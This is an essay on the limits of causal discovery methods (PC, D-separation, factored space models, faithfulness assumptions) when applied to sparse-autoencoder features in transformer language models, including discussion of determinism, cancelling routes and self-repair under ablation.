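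The construction produces a graph even from a wrong order. Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, an online copy of a paper from the 1980s, prove that every d-separation in the graph is a true independence, whatever the order. If we run the French and code example backwards, from D to A, we get D → C, C → B and C → A, plus an arrow from B to A, because the French and code features are dependent given C. This graph satisfies the Markov condition as a description of the data, but all four arrows are causally wrong. The forward version is causal because of our knowledge of the network, together with causal sufficiency.

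Without the requirement of no exact dependence, several smallest sets may exist. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives an example with three variables. A is a number between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, B is A plus a little noise, and X depends only on whether B is positive, apart from its own noise. A and B always have the same sign, so each screens off the other from X. The graphs A → B → X and B ← A → X both fit the data, and both respect the order A, B, X. Something similar could easily happen in a language model, where many features pass through from one layer to the next. If a layer-8 feature is active exactly when its layer-4 counterpart is, and a layer-12 feature depends only on whether they are active, no independence test can tell which of the two the layer-12 feature uses.

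When the conditions hold, one test per pair is enough. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026) explain in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* that X has an arrow to a later variable Y if and only if the two are dependent given every other variable that comes before Y.

Knowing only a partial order makes false arrows harder to avoid. Shojaie and Chen (2024), in *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs From Partial Orderings*, consider an earlier group of variables and a later group whose internal order is unknown. Conditioning only on the earlier group turns some indirect influences into false arrows. If X in the earlier group affects Y₁, which affects Y₂, the method also reports X → Y₂. Conditioning on the rest of the later group as well creates other false arrows, because that group includes colliders. Both problems disappear if the later variables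 don't influence one another. Features within one layer meet that requirement, but combining layers 8 and 12 into a single later group would bring the false arrows back.

So with a known order and causal sufficiency, the open question is which edges exist, not which way they point.

### The number of tests

A small SAE dictionary has 16,384 features, which make about 134 million pairs. Testing every pair conditional on each other feature in turn takes about 2.2 trillion tests, or 25 days at a million tests per second. Conditioning on every possible set of two features would take about 570 years at that rate.

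There would be no possible arrows if all the features came from one layer, and 67 million if half came from layer 4 and half from layer 8. In the second case, only layer-4 features could be parents of a layer-8 feature, so the number of tests with one conditioning variable would fall to about 550 billion. Spreading the same features over many layers would rule out fewer pairs.

PC avoids most of the larger tests if the early rounds delete most of the edges. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, proved that for Gaussian data it converges on the right edges even with very many variables, provided that each has few neighbours relative to the sample size. Glymour and colleagues consider it feasible for tens of thousands of variables when the graph is sparse. They describe a study of flowering time in the plant *Arabidopsis*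 that ran PC repeatedly on 21,326 genes and ranked them by estimated effect. Five of the top 25 were already known to affect flowering, and so did four of the nine others that experimenters could test in viable mutants. This is encouraging for using PC as a filter before intervening, though the study had only 47 plant samples and reveals little about the genes that the ranking missed.

A dense graph can make PC too slow even with far fewer variables. Franquesa Monés and colleagues found it too slow to use on simulated data for 100 genes, some of which had very many connections. Features in a language model may be closer to this case, because the prompt makes almost any two of them dependent, so with a large sample PC would delete few edges in its first round.

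The same paper shows how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the order. Let s be the size of the largest group of variables that are all connected to one another by edges left undirected in the equivalence class. Any constraint-based method needs at least 2ˢ − s − 1 tests to be sure of the class. For s = 20, that is more than a million tests for one group. The paper's algorithm, Greedy Ancestral Search, comes close to this minimum by working out which variables cause which others as it runs. PC's worst case depends instead on the largest number of neighbours of any variable, which can be much greater than s.

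A transformer's wiring provides that order without any testing, so the lower bound doesn't apply. One test per pair means at most 134 million tests, but the tests can be large, since each may condition on thousands of other features. *A Recursive Markov Boundary-Based Approach to Causal Structure Learning* (2020) identifies the same drawback in a method that conditions on all the other variables. Shojaie and Chen note that if the relations are linear, the task reduces to choosing predictors for each later variable, which is manageable even with more variables than samples. Features that switch on only above a threshold are unlikely to be linearly related.

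Limiting the number of parents reduces how many variables each test involves. Wocjan and colleagues prove that if no variable has more than Δ parents, a known order lets us find a suitable graph from the joint probabilities of 2Δ + 1 variables at a time, or seven variables if each has at most three parents. But a single layer-8 feature would still have about 730 billion possible sets of three parents among 16,384 layer-4 features, which is too many to search exhaustively.

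### Gradient-based search

*Differentiable Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) applies continuous optimisation to independence tests. Its method, DAGPA, stores a probability for every possible arrow and uses these to compute a smooth approximation to the probability that each pair of variables is d-separated, either unconditionally or given one other variable. It then adjusts the arrow probabilities to match the p-values of the tests. A p-value is the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the variables were independent. DAGPA gives borderline results less weight, whereas PC turns each p-value into a yes or no.

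This helped most with little data. On synthetic datasets of 100 samples, DAGPA matched the true independences better than PC, and with 10,000 samples the two were about equal. On measurements of 11 proteins, its ten best-ranked graphs scored between 0.75 and 0.98 for agreement with the independences of the accepted network, where 1 is perfect, while the other methods scored between 0.3 and 0.65. The largest experiment had 50 variables. The method assumes there are no hidden common causes, and it needs a p-value for every pair of variables given every third variable, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would again require all 2.2 trillion tests.

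### How errors spread

Each edge that PC deletes changes which tests it runs next, so with real samples the result can depend on the order of the columns in the data file. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (2012) removes this dependence for the undirected edges by updating the lists of neighbours only at the end of each round.

A wrong test result can also produce a wrong graph that agrees with every test PC ran. Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, give the example of a weak chain, X → Y → Z, with a coefficient of 0.2 on each arrow. The correlation between X and Z is only about 0.04. They report that tests usually miss it even with 10,000 samples, which seems too pessimistic for a standard test at the 5% level. By a rough calculation, such a test would detect it about 97% of the time with 10,000 samples, but would miss it about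 three times in four with 1,000. After a miss, PC deletes X – Z without having conditioned on Y, so it wrongly makes Y a collider (X → Y ← Z).

Knowing the layer order would fix this mistake. If X, Y and Z are in layers 4, 8 and 12, the arrow from Z to Y points from a later layer to an earlier one. PC found the right two edges, so reversing that arrow gives the correct graph. Layer order can't fix a missing edge, or an extra edge that points from an earlier layer to a later one.

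Faltenbacher and colleagues propose a coherency score, the share of a method's own test results that agree with its final graph. On a standard dataset of car specifications, PC finds no conflicts, yet the score is 0.917, so about one test in twelve contradicts the graph. A score of 1 doesn't guarantee a correct graph, as the weak chain shows. Tracking the score as the sample grows is more informative. If the assumptions hold, it rises to 1, but in their simulations with hidden common causes it levelled off below 1. Researchers can easily generate enough prompts to run this check on a feature graph, and a plateau below 1 would be evidence that more data won't fix the graph.

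## What happens to the tests when every activation is computed exactly from earlier ones?

Constraint-based discovery treats an independence as evidence that an arrow is missing. In a deterministic network, an independence can arise for another reason. If Y is a function of X, then Y is constant given X, so for any other variable W,

P(Y, W | X) = P(Y | X) × P(W | X),

because P(Y | X) is 1 for the value that Y must take and 0 for every other value. This holds whatever the graph looks like. Even if Y has a direct arrow to W, the two are independent given X, so the data are not causally faithful to the correct graph.

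### PC on three features

Suppose a layer-4 feature X has a strength of 0, 1, 2 or 3, each in a quarter of prompts. A layer-8 feature Y is 1 when X is at least 2, and 0 otherwise. A layer-12 feature Z copies Y but has the wrong value in 10% of prompts, equally often at every strength of X. The correct graph is X → Y → Z.

Y and Z are strongly related. Z is 1 in half of prompts, so its uncertainty is one bit, and knowing Y reduces this to 0.47 bits. Y and Z therefore share 0.53 bits of information, as do X and Z.

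PC starts with an edge between every pair and keeps all three in the first round because no pair is independent. In the second round, it tests X and Z given Y. When Y is 1, Z is 1 in 90% of prompts whether X is 2 or 3, so PC correctly deletes X – Z. It also tests Y and Z given X. When X is 3, Y is always 1, so Y adds no information about Z, and PC deletes Y – Z too. The final graph has only the edge between X and Y, with Z isolated.

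*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) describes the same failure for any chain whose first arrow is deterministic. The failure also occurs with real data. In *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2024) ran PC on 3,000 US census records that included both annual income and adjusted annual income, which is annual income multiplied by a constant. PC connected the two income variables only to each other, so its graph implies that income is unrelated to occupation, age and sex.

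More prompts would not help, because the extra independences are exact. Knowing the layer order would not help either, because the method that needs only one test per pair would test Y and Z given X, and X and Z given Y, and conclude that Z has no parents. The failure is detectable in this example, because PC's final graph implies that Y and Z are independent, but its first-round test showed that they aren't. The coherency score of Faltenbacher and colleagues would therefore fall below 1.

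### The intersection axiom

No faithful graph over X, Y and Z exists, so a better search algorithm would not find one. This is because d-separation satisfies the intersection axiom in every DAG, but some probability distributions violate it. The axiom is that if X and Z are independent given Y, and Y and Z are independent given X, then Z is independent of X and Y together. Verma and Pearl note that it holds for distributions in which every combination of values has a positive probability.

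The first independence implies that P(Z | x, y) = P(Z | y), and the second that P(Z | x, y) = P(Z | x). So P(Z | x) = P(Z | y) whenever x and y can occur together. If every x can occur with every y, all of these distributions are the same and Z is independent of both variables. In our example, X = 2 and X = 3 occur only with Y = 1, while X = 0 and X = 1 occur only with Y = 0. The equalities apply only within each half of the prompts, so Z can be 1 in 90% of the prompts in one half and 10% in the other.

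Any DAG that implies both conditional independences also implies that Y and Z are independent, which is false. So every DAG over the three features either implies a false independence or fails to imply a true one. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about a list of numbers, their mean, and a noisy copy of the mean. A layer's activations, a feature computed from them, and a later feature that depends on the first have much the same structure.

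### D-separation

In 1990, Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl published a version of d-separation for graphs with deterministic variables, called D-separation, with a capital D. To apply it, we enlarge the conditioning set by adding every deterministic variable whose parents are all in the set, because their values fix its value, and repeat until there is nothing left to add. We then apply ordinary d-separation with the enlarged set. *Bayes-Ball* (2013) describes the added variables as "effectively observed". Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, proves that this procedure is equivalent to the 1990 definition.

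In the three-feature example, X determines Y, so conditioning on X also adds Y to the conditioning set, and Y and Z are D-separated given X. Garrabrant and colleagues write that D-separation does not cover such cases, but it does in Mooij's formulation, where a path is blocked if the conditioning set determines either endpoint.

Suppose Y feeds a second layer-12 feature, W, whose errors are unrelated to Z's. Ordinary d-separation implies that Z and W are independent given Y. They are also independent given X because X determines Y, and D-separation accounts for this. Li and colleagues, following Glymour, list two ways in which determinism breaks causal faithfulness: the conditioning set determines one of the tested variables, or it determines another set that d-separates them.

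D-separation is complete, meaning that if two variables are not D-separated, some choice of functions and probabilities that fits the graph makes them dependent. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) uses this result in its proofs. The functions in a particular network may still create further independences. D-separation only accounts for parents determining their children, so if Y is computed as 2X, it ignores that Y also determines X.

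The extension of d-separation to deterministic variables adds very little on a transformer's full computation graph, where the prompt is the only root and everything else is a deterministic function of it. Like ordinary d-separation, it implies independence between two activations only when the conditioning set already determines one of them.

### Factored space models

Factored space models start with independent sources of randomness instead of arrows between variables. Garrabrant and colleagues represent the set of possible outcomes as a product of factors, Ω = Ω₁ × Ω₂ × … × Ωₙ, which we can picture as a grid with one axis per factor. An outcome's positions along the axes are independent of one another, and every variable is a function of those positions. A variable computed exactly from another is also a function of those positions, so it needs no special treatment.

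The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors from which we can compute it. For the three features, factor 1 is the strength of X, which has four values, and factor 2 is whether Z miscopies Y, which has two, so the grid has eight cells. X and Y both have the history {1}, and Z has the history {1, 2}. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. Y and Z are not structurally independent, because they share factor 1.

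Conditioning on an event removes some of the cells, which can change the histories. The history of a variable given an event is the smallest set of factors that determines the variable within the event and that the event does not tie to the remaining factors. For example, when two coins are flipped, the first coin's history is normally just that coin. Once we know that the coins match, we can infer each from the other, so the first coin's history includes both. This is how the theory accounts for the dependence that conditioning on a collider creates.

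Two variables are structurally independent given Z if, for every value z, their histories given Z = z don't overlap. In our example:

- Given X = 3, Y is always 1, so its history is empty and cannot overlap with Z's.
- Given Y = 1, X depends only on factor 1 and Z depends only on factor 2.

The same holds for the other values of X and Y. The model therefore implies both conditional independences but does not imply that Y and Z are independent, a combination that no DAG over the three features can produce.

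The paper's main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent given a third if and only if they are independent given it in every distribution that keeps the factors independent. This theorem covers any function of the factors, while the equivalent theorem for d-separation covers only variables that are nodes in a graph. Structural independence excludes independences that rely on exact probabilities. For example, the result of one fair coin is independent of whether it matches a second fair coin, but not if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time.

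The theory also defines an order in time. X comes strictly before Y if X's history is a proper subset of Y's. But X and Y have the same history in our example, so the theory can't order them, and we would still need the wiring to put the layer-4 feature before the layer-8 feature.

A more basic difficulty in applying the theory to a real network is that it requires independent factors, and all the randomness in a forward pass comes from the prompt. Tokens can't be the factors, because words in ordinary text depend on one another. If we treat the whole prompt as a single factor, every feature that varies has the same history, so two features are structurally independent only when the conditioning fixes one of them. This is no improvement on D-separation. The paper gives no algorithm for finding better factors from samples, and its theorem is limited to finite spaces and discrete variables.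 Garrabrant and colleagues say they are interested in applying the theory to neural network interpretability, but they don't develop that application.

A researcher could avoid the problem by building prompts from templates. If the subject, preposition and second noun in "The secretaries near the cars" are drawn separately at random, they are independent factors by construction. The theorem would then apply to features that are either on or off, though the results would describe only how the model handles those templates.

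The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* recommends factored space models for neural networks. It argues that no faithful DAG exists over activations because every neuron is a function of the layer below. The argument is good for complete layers, but I think it is too strong for a selection of features, because a few features in one layer need not determine any feature in the next. The post's experiments compare parts of a toy network by patching them, and don't try out the recommendation.

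### A hidden state determines the prompt

A hidden state is the complete residual stream vector at one position after some layer, and it determines more about the text than a few features do. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different last-layer hidden states at the last token, so in principle we can recover the entire prompt from that single vector.

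Two different prompts are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same activation vector, because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length and they map into a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. This holds even though individual parts of a transformer lose information. Normalisation, for example, discards a vector's overall scale.

For any two different prompts, the proof treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are smooth enough (real-analytic), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It isn't zero for all weights, because some weights give the two prompts different states, such as weights that make an attention head attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore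 have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same state. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair shares a state is also zero. A step of gradient descent cannot map a set of weights that has volume into a set that has none, so different prompts almost surely still have different states after training.

The theorem may not hold exactly in practice because it treats weights and activations as real numbers, while computers store them with finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also looked for collisions directly, comparing about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001.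 They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every possible next token to each, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none. Models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits also had no collisions.

They also recovered prompts in practice, using an algorithm that takes the hidden states at every position in one layer and finds the tokens one at a time, trying candidates until one reproduces the observed state. It reconstructed all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same inversion problem, states that GPT-2 meets all the theorem's conditions.

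These tests cover a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, but causal discovery also uses only a tiny fraction, so it is enough that prompts from the corpus don't collide.

### Conditioning on too much or too little

If a hidden state determines the prompt, it also determines every other activation in the forward pass, including those in earlier layers. Suppose two layer-4 features both influence the final state. Conditioning on the final state then makes both features constant, and therefore independent. D-separation doesn't predict this independence, because here an effect determines its causes. Under d-separation, the final state is a collider, so conditioning on it can make the features dependent. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* sketches an extension of the theorem to the model's output probabilities. If that extension holds, conditioning on the full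 output distribution would also make every activation constant.

In practice, a test that conditions on a whole state may still show a dependence. A common approach is to predict each feature from the state by linear regression and then check whether the prediction errors are correlated. Linear regression usually leaves errors because it can't extract everything the state contains. A sufficiently flexible regression, with enough data, would predict both features perfectly and leave no errors to correlate.

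The alternative is to condition on a few features, and then the problem is hidden common causes. Z has the wrong value in 10% of prompts, but nothing in a forward pass is random once the prompt is fixed. Something else in the text must cause the errors. The structural equation for a feature is really

feature := f(its parents in the graph, the rest of the prompt),

where the rest of the prompt plays the role of the noise term U. The proof of the Causal Markov condition requires the noise terms of different features to be independent. Here they are all functions of the same text, and nothing guarantees that they are independent.

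Suppose Z and W both copy Y and make errors only in poems, which are 20% of the prompts. Within poems, each is wrong half the time, independently of the other. Each is then wrong in 10% of all prompts, and both are wrong in 5%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent across all prompts. So Z and W are dependent given Y, and PC would wrongly draw an edge between them.

Adding a poetry feature to the conditioning set would fix this case, because within poems the two features go wrong for unrelated reasons. If the reasons were related, we would need to add more features. Each addition can remove a common cause, but it also reduces how much Z and W can vary. If we keep adding features, the conditioning set eventually determines Z or W, and the test becomes vacuous.

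A test is informative only if the conditioning set accounts for everything the two features share but leaves each some variation of its own. In factored-space terms, their remaining variation has to come from different factors. This is plausible for features that respond to unrelated parts of a long document, but much less so for two features at the same position, because both are functions of one vector.

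A researcher can at least check whether the conditioning set predicts one of the features almost perfectly. If it does, finding independence is very weak evidence that an arrow is missing.

### Discovery algorithms for deterministic relations

Several algorithms check for deterministic relations. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes one from 2006, by Wei Luo, which adds rules for detecting them during the independence tests. Another, by Ahmed Mabrouk and colleagues, detects them by calculating how much uncertainty about a variable remains once the others are known.

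The simplest way to use such a check is to ignore an independence whenever the conditioning set determines one of the two variables. In the three-feature example, PC would then ignore the independence of Y and Z given X and keep the edge between Y and Z. It would still delete the edge between X and Z, because Y determines neither of them. Orienting the remaining edges by layer order gives the correct graph, X → Y → Z.

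But, as in Peters's example, we can't determine from the independences which of the two earlier features Z uses. If Z applies the threshold directly to X, and nothing uses Y, the modified PC gives the same answer, which is now wrong. Patching Y would distinguish the two cases, because it changes Z only if Z uses Y.

Exact copies are harder still, because if Y always equals X, each determines the other. The modified PC then has to ignore both conditional independences, and it joins Z to both features. Jan Lemeire and colleagues extended PC with tests that detect when two variables carry equivalent information about a third. With these tests, a researcher would at least learn that the data aren't enough to determine which feature Z uses.

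Li and colleagues replace causal faithfulness with a weaker assumption. They assume that the true equivalence class has fewer edges than any other that satisfies the Causal Markov condition. Given enough data, an exhaustive search for the best-scoring graph then finds the true class. Exhaustive search is slow, so their algorithm, DGES, limits it. DGES detects the smallest groups of variables with a deterministic relation, runs a faster greedy search over all the variables, and then searches exhaustively only within those groups and their neighbours. In simulations, DGES and full exhaustive search were generally more accurate than greedy search alone or Glymour's adaptation of PC to deterministic systems. On data from drug trials with 32 variables, DGES correctly grouped height, weight and body mass index.

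However, our three features violate even the weaker assumption. The graphs X → Y → Z and Y ← X → Z both satisfy the Causal Markov condition with two edges, but they belong to different equivalence classes. The theorem that supports DGES excludes this case because it requires a variable to have fewer parents in a deterministic group than the size of the group minus one, so a variable can't have any parents in a group of two. Features that pass almost unchanged from one layer to the next form many nearly deterministic groups of two.

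DGES also fits a transformer poorly in other ways. It assumes independent noise and no hidden common causes, and a selection of features generally doesn't meet these assumptions. If we include every activation instead, all the variables belong to deterministic groups, and the theorem doesn't cover arrows inside those groups.

When features are nearly interchangeable, merging them into one variable might help. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) observes that causal faithfulness can fail among the components of a vector, such as temperatures at neighbouring points on a map, but hold between whole vectors. Merging a complete layer would go too far, because the resulting variable would determine the prompt.

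Günther and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for the hidden common causes, though they developed it for time series. One of their examples is river flow in several catchments that differ in unmeasured ways, such as altitude, that stay constant over time. They add a variable that labels the catchment. Conditioning on it holds all the constant differences fixed, even the unmeasured ones, while the flow still varies from day to day. The label also determines any constant differences that were measured, so the algorithm looks for their effects first, without conditioning on the label.

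We could similarly label each document in a corpus and treat its token positions as repeated measurements. Conditioning on the label would hold the document's topic, author and language fixed without fixing the features. This would improve on conditioning on whole prompts, but it would not remove common causes that change within a document, such as the subject of the current sentence. Neighbouring positions also share most of their context, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of separate documents.

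## Can a real connection leave no statistical trace?

Causal faithfulness can fail even when every variable has plenty of random variation of its own. Two routes of influence can cancel out, or a variable can respond only to a combination of its causes. In both cases, one variable directly affects another, but the two appear independent when tested as a pair.

### Cancelling routes

Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. If the two effects were equally large, women on the pill would get thrombosis as often as other women. In *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020) credit this example to Germund Hesslow (1976).

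Suppose a layer-4 feature X raises a layer-8 feature M, which raises a layer-12 feature Y, while X also lowers Y directly. Suppose also that the relations are linear and each feature has a variance of 1. If the strengths are 0.6 from X to M, 0.5 from M to Y and −0.3 from X to Y, the indirect effect is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which cancels the direct effect and leaves X and Y uncorrelated. If the direct strength is −0.28 instead, X and Y have a correlation of 0.02. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.01, so a test at the 5% level would miss this correlation about half the time.

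When the routes cancel, PC deletes the edge between X and Y in its first round and then makes M a collider, X → M ← Y. Marx and colleagues note that no independence test on the three variables can expose this mistake, because the wrong graph implies exactly the independences in the data. Layer order exposes it, because an arrow from Y to M would run from a later layer to an earlier one. The order also makes the missing arrow easy to find. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) point out in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that with three variables in a known order, we only need to test whether X and Y are independent given M, and the result depends only on the strength of the direct effect. In our example that partial correlation is about −0.25, which we could detect with a few hundred prompts.

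This remedy requires M to be on the researcher's list and causal sufficiency to hold. An unlisted property of the text could raise X and lower Y by just enough to hide a real arrow between them, and the researcher could not condition on that property. Patching X would reveal the arrow.

When the routes run through the network, patching X works no better than observation, because both routes carry the change and their effects on Y cancel. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, which causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive. But the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. To find the direct arrow from X to Y, an experimenter has to hold M fixed while changing X.

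### Exclusive-or

Suppose one feature is active when a review contains "good" rather than "bad", another is active when it contains "not", and a later feature is active when the verdict is favourable. Since "good" and "not bad" are favourable while "bad" and "not good" aren't, the verdict feature is the exclusive-or of the other two, meaning it is active when exactly one of them is.

Suppose half the reviews say "good" and half say "bad", half of each group contain "not", and "not" reverses the verdict. The verdict is then favourable in half of the "good" reviews and half of the "bad" ones, and in half of the reviews with "not" and half of those without. All three pairs of variables are independent, so the PC algorithm deletes every edge in its first round. The pairs are still independent in the version that Marx and colleagues analyse, where the output is sometimes wrong at random, so determinism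 isn't the cause.

Conditioning on the negation feature reveals the connection, because the verdict always agrees with the adjective when "not" is absent and is always the opposite when "not" is present. The method for a known order would therefore detect both arrows, but only if its test allows the relation to change direction, because a linear test averages the two opposite relations and detects nothing.

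Marx and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, 2-adjacency faithfulness, which requires only that a connection show up when we consider a variable together with up to two others. This is enough to detect an exclusive-or. We can't tell from the data alone which of the three variables is the effect, because each is the exclusive-or of the other two, but in a transformer the effect must be the one in the latest layer.

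The independences depend on exact balance. If only 10% of reviews contain "not", the verdict is favourable in 90% of those with "good" and 10% of those with "bad", so PC keeps the edge between that word and the verdict. SAE features are active on few tokens, so exact balance is unlikely in natural text, but researchers often balance their prompts by including every combination equally often. Templates like these would help with determinism because they supply independent factors, but they can hide an exclusive-or completely.

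### How improbable is cancellation?

The standard defence of causal faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. In the three-feature example, the direct strength would have to equal minus the product of the other two. The strengths that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space. A surface has no volume, so strengths drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing on it. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved the general result for linear Gaussian models in 1993, and Christopher Meek proved it for discrete variables in 1995.

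Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, extended the defence beyond these two classes. They proved that the faithful distributions form a dense, open set among all the distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for a given DAG. Every unfaithful distribution therefore has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and a small enough change to a faithful distribution leaves it faithful.

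The argument against exact cancellation may well hold after training. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof relies on gradient descent not moving randomly initialised weights onto a set with no volume, and the weights that produce exact cancellation plausibly form such a set. But the weights can still end up very close to that set, leaving a correlation too small for a test on a finite sample to distinguish from zero.

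Uhler and colleagues measured how often this happens by generating random linear graphs with connection strengths drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They looked for correlations, conditional or unconditional, that were close to zero even though the graph didn't require it. Among graphs with 10 variables and an average of two neighbours per variable, about 90% had at least one such correlation below 0.01 in magnitude, and about 70% had one below 0.001. A correlation of 0.001 reaches two standard errors only with about four million samples.

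The problem grows with the number of variables and arrows. Excluding weak arrows helps a lot in trees, where only one route connects any two variables, but hardly at all where there are many parallel routes, as there are in a transformer because of its residual stream. If one source feeds one target through eight intermediate variables in parallel, Uhler and colleagues' lower bound implies that at least 64% of the possible arrow strengths produce a correlation below 0.001.

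I think these percentages make the problem look worse than it is for feature graphs. Ten variables have up to 11,520 correlations and partial correlations, and a graph counts as a failure if even one of them is near zero. If the causal order is known, 45 tests are enough, one per pair, and in a linear model each test fails only if the arrow it tests for is weak. But each test has to condition on all the other earlier variables, which inside a transformer may leave almost no variation to test.

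### Does training produce cancellation?

The philosopher Holly Andersen raised a different objection to the standard defence in 2013. Its probabilities hold only if nothing in particular has set the strengths of the arrows, but evolved systems often have mechanisms that keep a quantity such as body temperature steady. Evolution favours strengths that balance, so we should expect cancellation in these systems. The cancellation need not be exact, because near-cancellation causes the same trouble for inference. Boeken and colleagues give the example of opening a window, which lets in cold air but also makes the thermostat turn up the heating, so the room temperature doesn't change.

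Gradient descent also selects connection strengths, but for how well they predict text. If one component always cancelled another completely, the pair would contribute nothing to the prediction, so it is hard to see why training would favour such a pair. Partial cancellation is more plausible, because a later component can correct an earlier one that overshoots.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a clear example in GPT-2 Small. When the prompt is "All's fair in love and", earlier components raise the logit (the score before the softmax) of "love" because the word has already appeared. Attention head 7 in layer 10 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. They attribute 76.9% of this head's effect on general web text to this behavior, which they call copy suppression, and found that it improves the model's calibration.

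Such a correction normally leaves part of the effect detectable. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. The net effect of 0.3x is smaller than the direct effect, but it would be easy to detect in a sample of ordinary size. The later component's activity also varies with x, so that connection is detectable too.

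### Self-repair

Removing the first component in that example reduces the logit by only 0.3x, because the later component stops subtracting 0.7x. This is one form of self-repair, in which later components make up for one that a researcher has ablated. Ablating a component means replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on an unrelated prompt.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer directly added to the logit of the model's preferred answer. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more, and late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the reduction in the logit. The model had been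 trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several models on general text. Repair was widespread but incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that they doubted it had a single explanation. Part of it was a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. By a rough estimate, this offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, and it doesn't require any later head or MLP to change its output to compensate.

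Their more speculative explanation does resemble one. The residual stream may hold a draft prediction whose remaining error each layer reduces, so if one head fails to do a task, a later head does it instead. They also list evidence against this, including that some basic kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, apparently aren't repaired.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components are already at work before the damage. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified one or two neurons responsible for just over half of the model's preference for "true" or "false" when judging a statement. They then changed those neurons' values in steps, from their normal values to the ones they take on a matching statement with the opposite answer.

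A component that switches on only after a loss would stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions of later components changed roughly in a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × signal,

where "own" is a constant and the signal runs from 1 in the intact model to −1 for the opposite answer. Of 81 later neurons and similar units, 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, so these units opposed the original neurons. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted steps left out of the fit fairly well. The mix of slopes may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units for their effects on words related to truth and falsity.

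Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, emphasise dormant backups. They used GPT-2 Small's well-studied circuit for completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where three heads copy "Mary" to the output. The gap between the two names' logits was originally 2.57, and ablating all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each group alone.

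The two findings are compatible. If a head's "own" term equals −γ, its contribution is zero in the intact model but grows steadily as the signal falls. That head would look dormant to anyone who ablated it alone, even though it responds to the signal.

Some evidence still suggests separate mechanisms. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from the context. The backup heads then contributed more, and the suppressing heads suppressed less. When it cut only the direct path from those heads to the later ones, the suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads no longer contributed more. McDougall and colleagues had also found two mechanisms in GPT-2 Small, where copy suppression explained 39% of the self-repair on a name-completion task.

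### What observation and ablation each miss

How a backup works determines whether observation can find it. A component that responds in proportion to an earlier signal leaves a trace whenever natural prompts vary that signal. McGrath and colleagues describe the opposite extreme with a toy model,

y = x + f,

where x normally equals an input u. The backup f is 0 as long as x = u, and becomes u if anything changes x.

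In natural data f is always 0, so no amount of data will reveal any arrow into or out of it. But the dependence between x and y is fully visible, which correctly suggests that x matters. If an experimenter sets x to 0, f becomes u and y doesn't change, so x looks unimportant. Ablating f alone also changes nothing. So observation misses only the backup, f, while ablating one component at a time misses both f and x. An experimenter who recorded f while ablating x would see f change.

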